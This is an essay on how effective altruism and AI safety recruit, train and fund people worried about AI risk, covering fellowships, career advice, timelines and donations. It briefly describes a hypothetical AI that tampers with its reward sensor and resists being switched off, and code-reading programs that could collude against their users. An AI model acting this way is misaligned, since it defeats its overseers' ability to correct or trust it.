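# From worry about AI risk to action: effective altruism, AI safety, and the criticism of how people are motivated

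## How did worry about AI become something people could work on?

AI safety is technical, policy and organisational work to reduce the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The term also covers the community that does this work. Much of that community's early money, and many of its early members, came from effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good with their money and working time. For about fifteen years the two groups have tried to turn worry about AI into career changes, donations and, lately, public campaigns.

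People fear different things about AI. Some fear loss of control, in which AI systems pursue ends that nobody intended and people can no longer stop them. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's official introduction, compares humanity's position after such an event to that of chimpanzees today. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky described one way this could start. A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. A capable enough system might learn that the surest way to get a high reward is to tamper with the sensor that reports it and keep anyone from switching the system off. It would then solve the problem as written without doing what its programmers intended. Other people fear misuse, in which a terrorist or dictator has an AI that does exactly what they want. Others fear concentration of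 power, in which a company or government pulls so far ahead that a tiny elite ends up in charge. A remedy for one of these dangers can leave the others in place. For example, an AI that always obeys its owner would end the worry about control, but it would also be very attractive to a would-be dictator.

### The reasoning that led effective altruists to AI

Effective altruists started mostly with global poverty, not AI. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement, defines it as a project of using evidence to work out how to benefit others as much as possible, then acting on the answer. Because it is not a fixed set of moral commitments, the answer can change. The reasoning is easiest to see in the early work on poverty. *Effective altruism in depth* puts the cost of saving a child's life with insecticide-treated bednets at about $5,500, an estimate from the charity researchers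 at GiveWell. Governments in rich countries will typically spend over $1 million to save a life. A donor who accepts those figures, and who does not mind where the child lives, has a strong reason to buy bednets.

Applying this reasoning to AI also requires the concepts of expected value, counterfactual impact and longtermism. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so a 10% chance of solving a whole problem counts the same as a certain 10% reduction in it. Counterfactual impact is the difference an action makes compared with what would have happened without it. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* points out that one more doctor does less good than a list of their patients suggests, because thousands of doctors are already at work. Longtermism is the view that improving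 the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. A longtermist considering human extinction counts the loss of everyone who would have lived later, as well as the deaths of people alive now.

To choose between whole problems, effective altruists ask how important each one is, how tractable (that is, solvable) and how neglected. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, illustrates the tests with health. Cancer is a more important problem than malaria because it causes 8% of the world's ill health against malaria's 2.7%. Mass immunisation of children does enormous good but is not neglected, since governments and large foundations already pay for it. Ageing is both important and neglected, and many scientists doubt that anyone can do much about it. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the tests become factors in a multiplication,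 which in simplified form runs:

good done by one extra person = (good done by solving the whole problem) × (share of the problem that doubling the effort would solve) × (1 ÷ number of people already working on it)

In an invented example, solving a problem would lower the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, 100 people work on it, and doubling their number would solve 1% of it. One more person then lowers the risk by 10% × 1% × 1/100, which is 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. With eight billion people alive, that saves 80,000 lives in expectation, not counting future generations. This is why people who reason this way can take a small probability so seriously.

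It is also why the inputs deserve suspicion. The second factor is the hardest to score, because it requires a forecast of work that nobody has done. The first depends on how one values different kinds of good. In the scoring table that 80,000 Hours published, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point scores the same as ending extreme poverty, and the organisation concedes that such trade-offs are extremely uncertain. When it scored problems in 2016, AI risk came out over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, according to EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. That result holds only on the baseline assumptions, which readers could change in a quiz that 80,000 Hours offered.

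Karnofsky, who ran the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), publicly applied the same tests when he made AI one of its priorities. On importance, he estimated at least a 10% chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. His impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely overall, but he thought the stakes were high enough to make up for that. On neglectedness, he found only a few organisations devoted to the risks. Most of them had ties to effective altruism, and few of their staff had experience in mainstream machine learning.

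His main doubt had long been whether people could make useful progress on the problem. Transformative AI might be more than a century away, and by then researchers might have abandoned the methods that today's safety work addresses. He changed his mind for two reasons. First, present methods were more likely to matter if there was a real chance of such AI within 20 years. Second, conversations about open technical problems had persuaded him that there was plenty worth doing whenever it came. He added that a philanthropist could usefully increase the number of people thinking about the risks, even if their first efforts led nowhere. He also warned that it would be easy to do harm, for instance by encouraging crude press coverage that led to bad regulation.

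Many members of the movement made the same shift. In a 2019 survey of effective altruists, Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 cause prioritization*, 42% of respondents had changed the cause they focused on since joining. Of those who changed, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% had moved towards reducing catastrophic risks and safeguarding the long-term future. Each group was a little under a quarter of all respondents. Global poverty had clearly led the first of these surveys, in 2015, but by 2024 AI risk had caught up. In Julie Pedersen and David Moss's *EA Survey 2024 cause prioritization*, 35% of about 1,850 respondents called AI a top priority and 30% said the same of global health and poverty. The most engaged members lean further towards AI. But when asked to divide up EA's resources, the average respondent in 2024 still gave slightly more to helping people in the near term than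 to longtermist causes. The surveys will also have missed most of the people who disliked the change enough to leave.

A person doesn't have to be a longtermist to make this move. Anyone who expects dangerous AI within ten years has reason enough to worry about people already alive, which led a reader of the 2024 results to ask the survey team whether longtermism was necessary. MacAskill also thinks that longtermism matters little to the case, given how fast he expects the change to come. Within the movement, though, Pedersen and Moss found that respondents who agreed with longtermism, or who were comfortable backing long shots, tended to rank AI higher.

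### From a few dozen people to over a thousand

Worry about AI risk is older than the effective altruism movement. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for AI, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. At first he wanted to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most economically valuable intellectual work. Siméon Campos and Daniel Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, date the institute's change of direction to 2005, after its staff realised that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might wipe humanity out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in the same decade. Both groups were small and depended on a handful of donors. They supplied much of the vocabulary that AI safety researchers still use, including "alignment" for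 getting an AI's goals to match human values. Critics complained that only a minority of the people in these groups had a background in technical AI research.

Effective altruism took shape a few years later, at first mostly elsewhere. Giving What We Can started in 2009, and its members pledge to give at least 10% of their income for the rest of their lives. MacAskill's *The Definition of Effective Altruism* later put their number at over 3,500. 80,000 Hours, named after the length of a working life, followed in 2011, the same year a group of Oxford academics chose the name "effective altruism". *What is effective altruism?*, an early introduction, lists giving to fight poverty, career advice and animal welfare among the movement's activities, and describes them as "just our current best guesses".

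Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) became a bestseller and brought the argument to people who had never read a rationalist blog. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the newly founded Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy began its AI programme the next year and had made $330 million in grants in the field by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff. The money paid for fellowships, conferences, university research and a series of new organisations. This created jobs for people who found the argument convincing, who had previously had few places to apply.

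The new funding also shifted opinion within the field. MIRI's staff thought alignment was extremely difficult and expected AI to improve suddenly. Karnofsky and the researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano expected gradual progress and more manageable technical problems, and they favoured working closely with the companies that build AI. Amodei and Christiano each led the safety team at OpenAI, and Amodei later left to start a rival company, Anthropic.

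Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, made in this period, shows how hard it is to judge counterfactual impact in practice. Critics say the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so accelerated the technology that worried the donor. Defenders reply that without it OpenAI would have turned to other funders or raised its next money slightly earlier, so the grant barely changed the pace of AI and may have given the donor some influence over safety. The dispute is about what would have happened without the grant, which nobody can check. Campos and Schiff contrast this with environmental campaigning, where people can at least measure water quality or carbon emissions.

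More of the public began to worry about AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2023, the heads of the leading AI companies and hundreds of professors signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Governments took an interest, and funders moved more money into AI policy.

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026) estimates that the field grew from a few dozen people working full time in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025. The total depends on who is counted. *Effective altruism in depth* gives a figure of "a few thousand" researchers on alignment alone, and it is easy to miss university researchers who do relevant work without calling it AI safety. Still, a roughly thirtyfold increase is too large to result only from how the field is defined.

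80,000 Hours attributes some of the increase to public interest in AI and much of it to field-building: recruiting, training, funding and connecting people who work on AI safety. It is itself a field-builder, so it has a stake in that explanation, and the release of ChatGPT alone would have drawn many people in. The growth also changes the calculation first used to recommend the field. If the number of people working on a problem rises thirtyfold and nothing else changes, the next recruit has a thirtieth of the impact under the formula. 80,000 Hours replies, in effect, that the AI industry has grown even faster than AI safety, in both staff and funding. That is a fair reply, but the case for joining now has to rest more on the size of the danger and the usefulness of the work, and less on how few people are doing it.

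### What is effective altruism for now?

A student who worries about AI today can join a campus AI safety group, take an online course, win a fellowship and find a job without meeting an effective altruist. Some of this separation was deliberate. In 2022 Claire Zabel, a grantmaker, advised recruiters who wanted to reduce the risk of human extinction to talk more about that risk and less about effective altruism. Later that year FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism, collapsed, which gave people another reason to drop the label. 80,000 Hours made AI its main focus in 2025.

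MacAskill, in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), thinks the separation has gone too far. He disagrees both with colleagues who regard effective altruism as a legacy movement that found the key problem of the age and can now fade away, and with those who want it to return to global health, animal welfare and giving. He would be sorry to see the movement remembered as "little more than a bootloader for the AI safety movement" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system). He wants effective altruists to take on the problems of a world with AGI that most AI safety researchers don't work on, such as coups carried out with the help of AI, the moral status of AI systems, and how space is governed.

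MacAskill's main argument is again neglectedness, now applied to AI safety itself. Technical safety research has well-organised fellowships, and some employers offer starting pay of roughly $1 million a year, including shares. The newer problems have almost nothing of the kind. He also applies the argument to universities. If the typical member of a student group is 20 and needs three years to become useful, someone recruited in 2025 starts contributing in 2028, which may be late for technical safety work if AGI comes soon. Such a recruit is better suited to problems that will remain after AGI arrives. MacAskill concedes a strong case on the other side, because interest in AI is booming and an AI safety group can benefit from that interest in a way that an EA group cannot. He concludes that campuses should have both kinds of group where possible.

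He also says others have urged on him the view that people with an EA background do better safety work because they ask which problem matters most before they start. He supports this partly with a list of prominent safety researchers who have posted or commented on the movement's online forum. Posting or commenting requires little involvement in the movement, and the list cannot show whether these researchers became prominent because of the movement's ideas or because its members entered the field early.

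MacAskill's worry is mostly strategic, but other effective altruists have a moral one. An organisation that wants influence over AI policy has good reasons to hire people with conventional credentials, work on respectable, lower-stakes questions and keep quiet about its founders' philosophy. After enough of these compromises, its staff may care about the organisation's standing but forget why it wanted that standing. On this view, people in AI safety need to keep asking whether their work does more good than, say, preventing malaria or ending factory farming, and a community that stops asking is likely to drift from its original aims. The obvious reply is that a movement that requires newcomers to engage with moral philosophy will stay small, and even those who voice the worry accept that some compromise is worth making.

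Whatever the label, newcomers have been told much the same thing, that the danger is enormous, too few people are working on it, and they could be one of those people. Critics say this appeal leads people to overcommit, giving up more of their health, relationships, savings or other options than is good for them or the cause. Another criticism is that it makes people complacent, because they relax once something is being done and never check whether it reduces the risk.

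## What is a worried person advised to do with their career?

The standard advice to someone who worries about AI is to find a job that reduces the risk. Karnofsky's reason, given in Cold Takes' *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, is that people are generally far better at their jobs than at anything else they do. Field-builders now run enough programmes to take a newcomer from a first worry to a job in the field. That newcomer might be a software engineer in her late twenties with a good salary, no background in AI and a growing fear that the technology will end badly.

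### From a video to a job

The engineer might begin with one of 80,000 Hours' long, documentary-style videos about AI risk. Interested viewers can go on to *What should you do next?*, where the organisation asks whether they work at a frontier AI company (one that builds the most capable models), hold political or public influence, or have professional skills that bear on how people build and use AI. It gives each group a different argument for acting now. It tells company employees that they have rare influence that may soon disappear, and people with a public platform that opinion on AI has not yet split along party lines. It tells professionals like the engineer that whole fields are still working out how to respond, so someone willing to learn about AI can have a lot of influence on them.

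The next step is a course, usually BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, which is free and takes 25 hours over five days or five weeks. For each unit she reads and writes for three hours, then joins about eight others and a facilitator for a two-hour video call. The syllabus covers the race to build AGI, then loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse. In the last unit, "Start Contributing", participants choose a focus and make a plan. BlueDot has trained 12,000 people across its courses.

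BlueDot Impact rejects more than half of the applicants to its AGI strategy course. *Is the AGI strategy course right for you* describes turning down people from prestigious institutions who wrote three-word applications, and accepting people with modest job titles who were already writing, building things or applying for roles. BlueDot wants a more specific plan than "apply for fellowships", a line it sees in dozens of applications every round, and tells applicants to ask themselves whether they will act within six months. Because it picks people who were likely to do something anyway, its alumni's later careers are weak evidence of the course's effect.

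A student would probably meet a campus group around this stage. According to a job advertisement, DailyRemote's *Head of SPAR*, one fellowship scheme has helped the network of AI safety university groups grow from a few dozen to nearly 100.

80,000 Hours also offers one-to-one calls with advisers, who discuss a person's options, introduce them to experts and offer continuing support. One user says an adviser introduced them to the chief of staff of SaferAI, another organisation in the field, who encouraged the user to apply for a job there. The user got the job within a few weeks. 80,000 Hours chose to publish this testimonial, so it shows a call at its best. The service gives priority to people whose impact the staff think they can increase the most.

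Fellowships are the main route to paid work. In SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, professionals supervise newcomers on part-time, remote projects. MATS offers a similar full-time apprenticeship, with mentors from AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups. People more interested in policy can apply to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), whose *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* gives fellows two weeks to choose a project and ten weeks to carry it out. Horizon funds people to work in the US government and Washington think tanks.

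| Programme | Time | What participants get | Who gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | 25 hours, online | Discussion group and facilitator | Fewer than half of applicants |
| SPAR | 5–20 hours a week for three months, remote | A mentor, and a demo day that AI safety organisations attend | Over 400 of more than 2,000 applicants a round |
| MATS | 12 weeks, full time | $15,000, a $12,000 computing budget, housing and meals | About 120 of 2,200 applicants in summer 2026 |
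| GovAI | 12 weeks | A mentor, seminars and workshops | People who want to help decision-makers prepare for advanced AI |
| Horizon | One to two years, full time | Funding, policy training and help finding a host office | People with relevant knowledge, with or without formal credentials |

These odds are typical. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, cites acceptance rates of 3–10% for the selective full-time programmes and about 1.6% for the one Anthropic runs. Because advisers tell people to apply widely, the same person is counted in several of these rates, and her chance of getting at least one place is better than any single rate suggests.

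A rejection is also weaker evidence about her ability than she might think. MATS (2026) compared its admissions decisions with the marks that mentors later gave the fellows. In three intakes, a coding test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with their later marks. The whole application explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in marks, depending on the intake. Mentors marked only the people who got in, so the test may still have kept out some who would have struggled. But for applicants near the cutoff, a good deal of the outcome is luck.

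The last step is a job or a grant. BlueDot gives career transition grants and backs participants who want to start something new. After one five-day course for would-be founders, it gave £50,000 to a start-up that prices the risks of AI models, according to BlueDot Impact's *Announcing incubator week v2*. Horizon (2026) runs an accelerator for mid-career professionals who need money and contacts during the three to twelve months it takes to move into AI policy. MATS fellows can apply for a further six to twelve months of funding, and roughly 80% of applicants get it, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*.

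Benjamin Todd, the co-founder of 80,000 Hours, thinks an efficient person can do much of this in about three months. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he recommended taking a crash course, choosing a broad path, and then talking to as many people in the field as possible. He thinks the most useful question to ask them is what to do next to be in the best possible position for a particular job in three months. Meanwhile, the newcomer should apply for everything suitable and build a project to show employers. Someone who gets no offers should spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere, or contribute through their current job. Todd acknowledges how likely it is to get no offers, since many of these jobs have a lot of applicants per place.

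### The main adviser narrows its advice

The video, the call and the job board in this story all come from 80,000 Hours, so its priorities strongly affect what newcomers hear. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 while still advising on many others. In spring 2025 it decided to concentrate on AGI. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives three main reasons: AGI might arrive much sooner than most of the staff had expected five years earlier, governments had not yet settled the laws and norms that would govern it, and the organisation was well placed to help more people act before those rules were settled.

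Existing articles on other problems would stay online, but the staff would do little or no new research on careers outside AI. Only about 12 of the 38 main podcast episodes released in 2024 had been about AI, and the team now expected around 80% to be. The announcement originally referred to AGI by 2030. In early 2026 the staff changed this to "within the next decade" because they had come to think AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but they kept the strategy.

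When 80,000 Hours (2025) posted the news on the effective altruism movement's online forum, many readers objected, including some who work on AI. An organiser at the University of Chicago said his group ends its introductory programme by asking members to sign up for a call with 80,000 Hours. The organisers were already uncomfortable presenting the calls as good for every kind of career when they knew how much the advisers favoured AI, and now they would probably stop asking. Another reader thought that sending students to an adviser whose advice "can only lead one way" would be a bit of a bait and switch. Others asked for a separate AI brand, so that 80,000 Hours could keep advising people on many causes under the name it had spent thirteen years building.

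The staff replied that they didn't have time to create a new site, and that an organisation with no fixed loyalty to any cause should tell people which one it thinks most pressing. They conceded that they might lose part of their audience. One said losing people who would otherwise have discovered effective altruism through the site was "definitely a hit". The chief executive answered that bringing people into the movement was not the organisation's purpose.

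I think the best argument for the change came from a reader who said that announcing a strong view is more honest than keeping up an appearance of openness. But while our engineer, who already worries about AI, loses nothing, a student who wants to do good and has no view about AI now gets thinner and older material on everything else. The smaller services that readers suggested as replacements reach far fewer people.

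The strategy now on the 80,000 Hours website is as focused as the announcement promised, covering AI systems that seek power, extreme concentration of power, and biological threats that AI makes worse. The organization aims to reach English-speaking students and professionals, typically aged 18 to 45, who are unusually able and open to "scope-sensitive" altruism, or caring much more about a problem that affects a million people than about one that affects a thousand. Its staff also count the chatbots that serve these people as part of the audience. They assume that a small number of people have most of the impact in the areas that matter most, and that those people tend to show great potential when young.

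But one more reader costs the website almost nothing, and the staff are content for people outside the target group to use it. As a result, many people read advice written for someone else. If a 50-year-old nurse finds none of the paths realistic, that reflects the intended audience and is very weak evidence about whether she could help.

### Planning without knowing how much time is left

A career plan that takes ten years to produce results will not help if the decisive events happen in three. Todd therefore considers three timelines. In the shortest, companies automate AI research within a couple of years, and AGI follows around 2028 to 2030. In the medium one, obstacles such as slower growth in computing power delay automated research until the early 2030s. In the longest, current methods reach their limits and progress stalls, possibly for decades.

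Some people argue for acting as though the short scenario were certain. They say it's the most dangerous because the world would be least prepared, and that each person could make a large difference because so few would be working on the problem. If it doesn't happen, they can find something else to do. Todd replies that many people would have little to offer by then. Someone who has just started university may not have graduated by 2029, whereas someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. In *Your Biggest Lever*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he therefore encouraged listeners to ask when their own impact will peak, rather than exactly when AGI will arrive.

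The calculation behind this is simple. For each year, take the value of a unit of good work done then, allowing for the chance that it comes too late, and multiply it by how much good work you'll be able to do. Say that a unit of work is worth 10 in 2028, 4 in 2032 and 0.5 in 2036. A student whose ability rises from 1 to 6 to 12 over those years scores 10, 24 and 6, so she should aim for 2032. A senior official whose ability goes from 10 to 11 to 12 scores 100, 44 and 6, and should act at once. (Todd describes the best year as the one where the falling curve crosses the rising one. Strictly, it's the year when their product is largest.)

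I made these numbers up, and the student's answer depends heavily on them. If work in 2032 is worth only 1.5, her score for that year drops to 9 and she should hurry too. Nobody knows the true figures. Todd was shocked in February 2026 when forecasters he respects gave a 10% chance that AI research would be automated that year. So a student can't use the method to decide what to do, but it does show why two people with the same beliefs about AI should sometimes make different plans.

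*Policy career planning* puts more weight on being ready soon. It divides policy work into a "proactive mode" and a "chaos mode", in which events move fast and decisions suddenly become possible. When a pandemic came, some people had spent years writing plans that suddenly mattered, while others had prepared nothing but were in the right post and reacted quickly. The paper advises anyone in policy who hasn't rethought their career in the past few months to do so, and to ask where they want to be when the chaos starts. This is compatible with Todd's advice for a mid-career official, but harder to reconcile with telling a 20-year-old to spend a decade working their way up.

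Todd also advises people who can't settle on a scenario to have a preferred plan (A), some nearby alternatives (B) and a safe fallback if everything goes wrong (Z). SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026) calls this the ABZ framework.

### The engineer compares her options

80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* lists nine AI-focused paths, including hardware, grantmaking and work related to China. Suppose the engineer has narrowed them down to technical safety research, information security, policy and field-building. To choose among these, she has to ask how well she fits each job, what would happen if someone else took it, how soon she could be useful, and whether the skills will keep their value. The size of the problem doesn't help her much in choosing, since all four address AI risk.

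Research is the quickest option to try. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, a strong software engineer can apply straight away for jobs contributing to experimental research, even without a machine learning background. For those who want preparation first, Larkin lists a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London for people who know Python and some mathematics, which pays for travel, accommodation and meals.

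Information security means stopping thieves and foreign governments from stealing powerful models. Karnofsky thinks the work takes either existing expertise or a willingness to start in a junior role. The skills are also in demand outside AI, so a worried person could leave the field without starting over. But good security doesn't protect against a dangerous system in the hands of the company that built it.

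Karnofsky considers government work suitable for generalists but slow to produce results, so it relies on the medium scenario coming true. The engineer would bring technical knowledge that many policy offices lack, and Horizon has already helped engineers and data scientists make this move. Field-building suits generalists as well. The organisations that 80,000 Hours surveyed often named operations work, such as management, hiring and accounting, as their biggest shortage.

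Considering who else would take a job can change which job looks best. Suppose a worried person would do 100 units of good a year in a research post, where the runner-up would do 90, and 60 in a policy post, where the runner-up would do 30. She would do more good in the research post, but taking it adds only 10 units, while taking the policy post adds 30. MATS has about 18 applicants for every offer, so many research jobs probably have a strong runner-up. This calculation leaves out any good the runner-up would do in another job, and if the research post would otherwise stay empty, she adds the full 100 units by taking it.

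The advisers mostly agree on personal fit. *AGI safety career advice* tells people to choose primarily by what they are really good at and really enjoy. Karnofsky thinks it's better to stay out of AI-related jobs for a while and build skills than to rush into a mediocre fit. Todd worries less about enjoyment, because he has seen people grow interested in work they first took up for its importance. His example is Jess Whittlestone, an Oxford philosophy student who wanted to study the mind, tried evidence-based policy instead, and later led the AI policy team at a British think tank. But a careers book is less likely to include people who tried the same thing and stayed bored.

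A career choice also depends on which skills will last, and Todd warns that AI could take over a job quickly. If AI can do 0.5% of a job this year and its share grows eightfold annually, it does 4% next year, 32% the year after and nearly everything the year after that. According to Qureshi's (2026) summary of the interview, Todd expects messy judgement, social skills and complex physical work to become more valuable, along with anything that makes AI systems more useful, such as reviewing the code they write. For our engineer, this favours a research job where she decides what to test and whether to believe the result over one that consists mostly of implementing other people's ideas. It also favours policy, where much of the work is persuading people.

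I think she should apply for research jobs and fellowships first, because she can find out within months whether she is good at the work, and she gives up little if she isn't. Security is a sensible second choice. If she is more persuasive than most engineers and can tolerate a slow start, policy may well be better than either. She should treat any such ranking as tentative. Even 80,000 Hours, which uses expected value, says it doesn't take the calculations literally.

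### The argument for recruiting other people

Field-building is especially attractive because one person's effort can multiply. The engineer adds one researcher to the field if she does safety research herself, but she might add five if she spends the same year persuading others to do it. This was part of Todd's reasoning around 2015, when he kept building the effective altruism movement instead of working on AI directly. Movement-building also suited his skills, he was still unsure about AI, and members of a general movement could switch to another cause later.

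The argument depends on how good the recruiter's own work would have been and on the premise that people of similar ability are fairly easy to persuade. Suppose she recruits five people in one year, each is half as good as she would have been, and 40% of them would not otherwise have entered the field. The gain is 5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or one extra worker as good as she would have been. If each recruit takes three years to become useful, as MacAskill assumes for a typical student, and ten years remain in which the work can matter, her year of recruiting adds seven years of research. If only four years remain, it adds one, the same as if she had spent the year doing research herself.

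If she is exceptional and her recruits are only a tenth as good as she is, the gain falls to a fifth of a worker and she needs eight years to break even. So an organisation that believes a few people have most of the impact should want to find those people but be reluctant to make them recruiters.

The persuasion premise looks weaker than it did in 2015. 80,000 Hours explicitly assumes that it can attract and engage people of very high ability, but the field no longer lacks willing applicants of ordinary ability. Persuading one more of them to join the 2,200 competing for places at MATS mostly adds another rejection. Recruiting an outstanding applicant is more useful, since the MATS analysis concluded that the quality of its fellows depends more on who applies than on how the staff choose among them. The argument for persuading others can also be taken too far, because somebody has to do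 the research.

Todd has applied this reasoning to his own career. As his AI timelines shortened, he came to think the case for working directly on AI was growing stronger, and he has spent the last few years doing so.

### An appeal written for mathematicians

Because able people are hard to find, some recruiters now write for a single profession. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) openly tries to recruit mathematicians. He contrasts the "artisanal" mathematician, who values a proof for its beauty and the understanding it brings, with the "industrial" one, who uses AI to prove more. He invites both to try being a "civic" mathematician, who asks which theorems would most help humanity steer its own technology. He organizes the paper by field so that readers can turn straight to their own, and ends each section with at least one open problem that requires no experience in AI safety.

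The section on logic, for example, begins with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, though both would be better off if both cooperated. Suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, even though each first needs a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic from the 1950s. If a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the theorem implies that the system can prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If it is provable, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, and the system can prove that this is so. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, so both programs cooperate.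 A real program can't search forever, so Levine's open problem is how long the search needs to be.

This requires much less of people than most career advice does. A logician can start on the problem right away without leaving her university, moving to Berkeley or reading any moral philosophy, and she gets a surprising theorem along the way. But a problem chosen to appeal to logicians may do little to reduce the danger. Levine acknowledges that here, programs that can read each other well enough to cooperate could also collude against the people they work for. He also points out that somebody has to define what an AI system should do, and decide how to measure it, before engineers can train or test it. That seems to me a better reason for a mathematician to get involved, although the puzzle is less enticing.

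## What can people do who keep their jobs?

Most people who worry about AI will never work on it. Some can't afford a year of fellowships and short contracts, and others apply and are turned down. They can still fund other people's work or help pressure politicians. The software engineer could do both without quitting her job.

### Earning to give

Earning to give means taking or keeping a well-paid job to donate a large part of the salary. The argument for it is based on counterfactual impact. If an engineer wants a research job that a strong runner-up would fill in her place, she may do more good by keeping her current job and funding a post that would not otherwise exist.

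Suppose she earns $200,000 and gives away half. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a guide for people seeking grants, uses the rule of thumb that an employee costs an organisation about twice their salary, including taxes, office space and computing. A researcher on $100,000 costs $200,000, so her gift pays for half of one. If nobody else would have filled the research job, she should keep earning only if the researcher she pays for is more than twice as good as she would have been. But if the runner-up is 90% as good as she is, she adds only a tenth of a researcher by taking the job, and donating is much better. If she instead gives a tenth of her salary, as members of Giving What We Can pledge to do, her gift also pays for a tenth of a researcher, and the two options are equal.

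This assumes that a lack of money stops the organisation from hiring, which was a safer assumption ten years ago. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, spent about $46 million on AI safety by itself. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. A $20,000 gift would have been about 1/450 of the whole field's spending in 2017, but is only 1/50,000 of the $1 billion from this one funder.

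The 2017 figure covers every funder, while the 2026 figure covers only one and includes money that recipients will spend over several years, such as a $68 million grant to the research group Epoch AI. The rise is enormous by any measure, and it surprised even the people in charge. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving's chief executive warned in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the foundation's AI giving might not increase dramatically that year.

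A few other grantmakers matter to anyone who wants to give or receive money. The typical grants below come from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* and cover the years up to 2024.

| Grantmaker | Main source of money | AI safety grants |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna | Median of $257,000, mostly to organisations |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | The investor Jaan Tallinn | Median of $100,000; about $30 million in 2023 |
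| Long-Term Future Fund | Individual donors and Open Philanthropy | Median of $25,000, often to one person |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors it advises, and a pooled fund | Grants to organisations its staff have investigated |

Small donors can give to the Long-Term Future Fund or to Longview's pooled fund, where staff choose the recipients and can respond to an urgent request within days. Small donors have never supplied much of the funding for AI safety. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* guesses that the thousands of people in Giving What We Can together contribute about $1 million a year to it.

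Much of the large donors' money pays for programs that help people move into AI safety, which the engineer has just decided not to do. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* by team member Asya Bergal. The team has funded MATS, BlueDot Impact, 80,000 Hours and university groups. The foundation has also come to think that people are scarcer than money. It reports more promising projects than people to work on them, and its own growth depends mainly on how fast its staff can assess proposals. This shortage of people weakens the case for earning to give to work that Coefficient already wants to fund.

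### What a grant does for the person who gets it

Whether an individual acts can still depend on money. Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He spent the next seven years preparing for AI safety work, studying for degrees in cognitive science, computer science and machine learning. In 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund gave him a grant to do safety research alongside his PhD. He then paused the PhD, took part in MATS and founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

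Hobbhahn had believed for years that AI was dangerous before he received a grant. He told Bergal that he had really wanted to do the work but kept asking himself whether it was financially responsible and what would happen to a stable career. The grant removed these reasons for waiting, and he said "there was no excuse anymore". It also encouraged him that somebody else thought he was good enough to bet money on.

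Bergal admits to some cherry-picking in her examples, and nobody collects the stories of people whose grants led nowhere. Hobbhahn also credits the people who encouraged him and says Apollo would not exist without MATS. Still, he explains how a modest sum can have an outsized effect. A donor who can't leave her job can pay someone else's rent for a few months while that person finds out whether they can quit.

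### Do small donors still matter?

The usual objection to small donations is that they replace large ones. If the engineer gives $20,000 to a group that Coefficient Giving would have supported anyway, Coefficient can give that group $20,000 less. Her money in effect pays for whatever Coefficient funds next, which she might not have chosen.

Trevor Levin answered this objection in *A case for donating to AI risk reduction* (2024), when he worked on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy. Several of his senior colleagues disagreed with him. He thinks small donors can do things that a large foundation can't. Some organisations need money from many sources to stay independent or look independent. Some opportunities, such as an event next month or one person's career change, are too small or too urgent for a foundation to find and assess in time. The law caps gifts to political candidates, so a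 billionaire can't simply replace a thousand ordinary donors. Large funders also rule out whole areas of work.

Levin thinks people who already work in AI safety have an extra advantage as donors because they hear about projects early and can judge them. One reader worried that this means giving money to friends and colleagues. Levin agreed that donors should count such ties heavily against a donation, and suggested looking for good work by people thousands of miles away.

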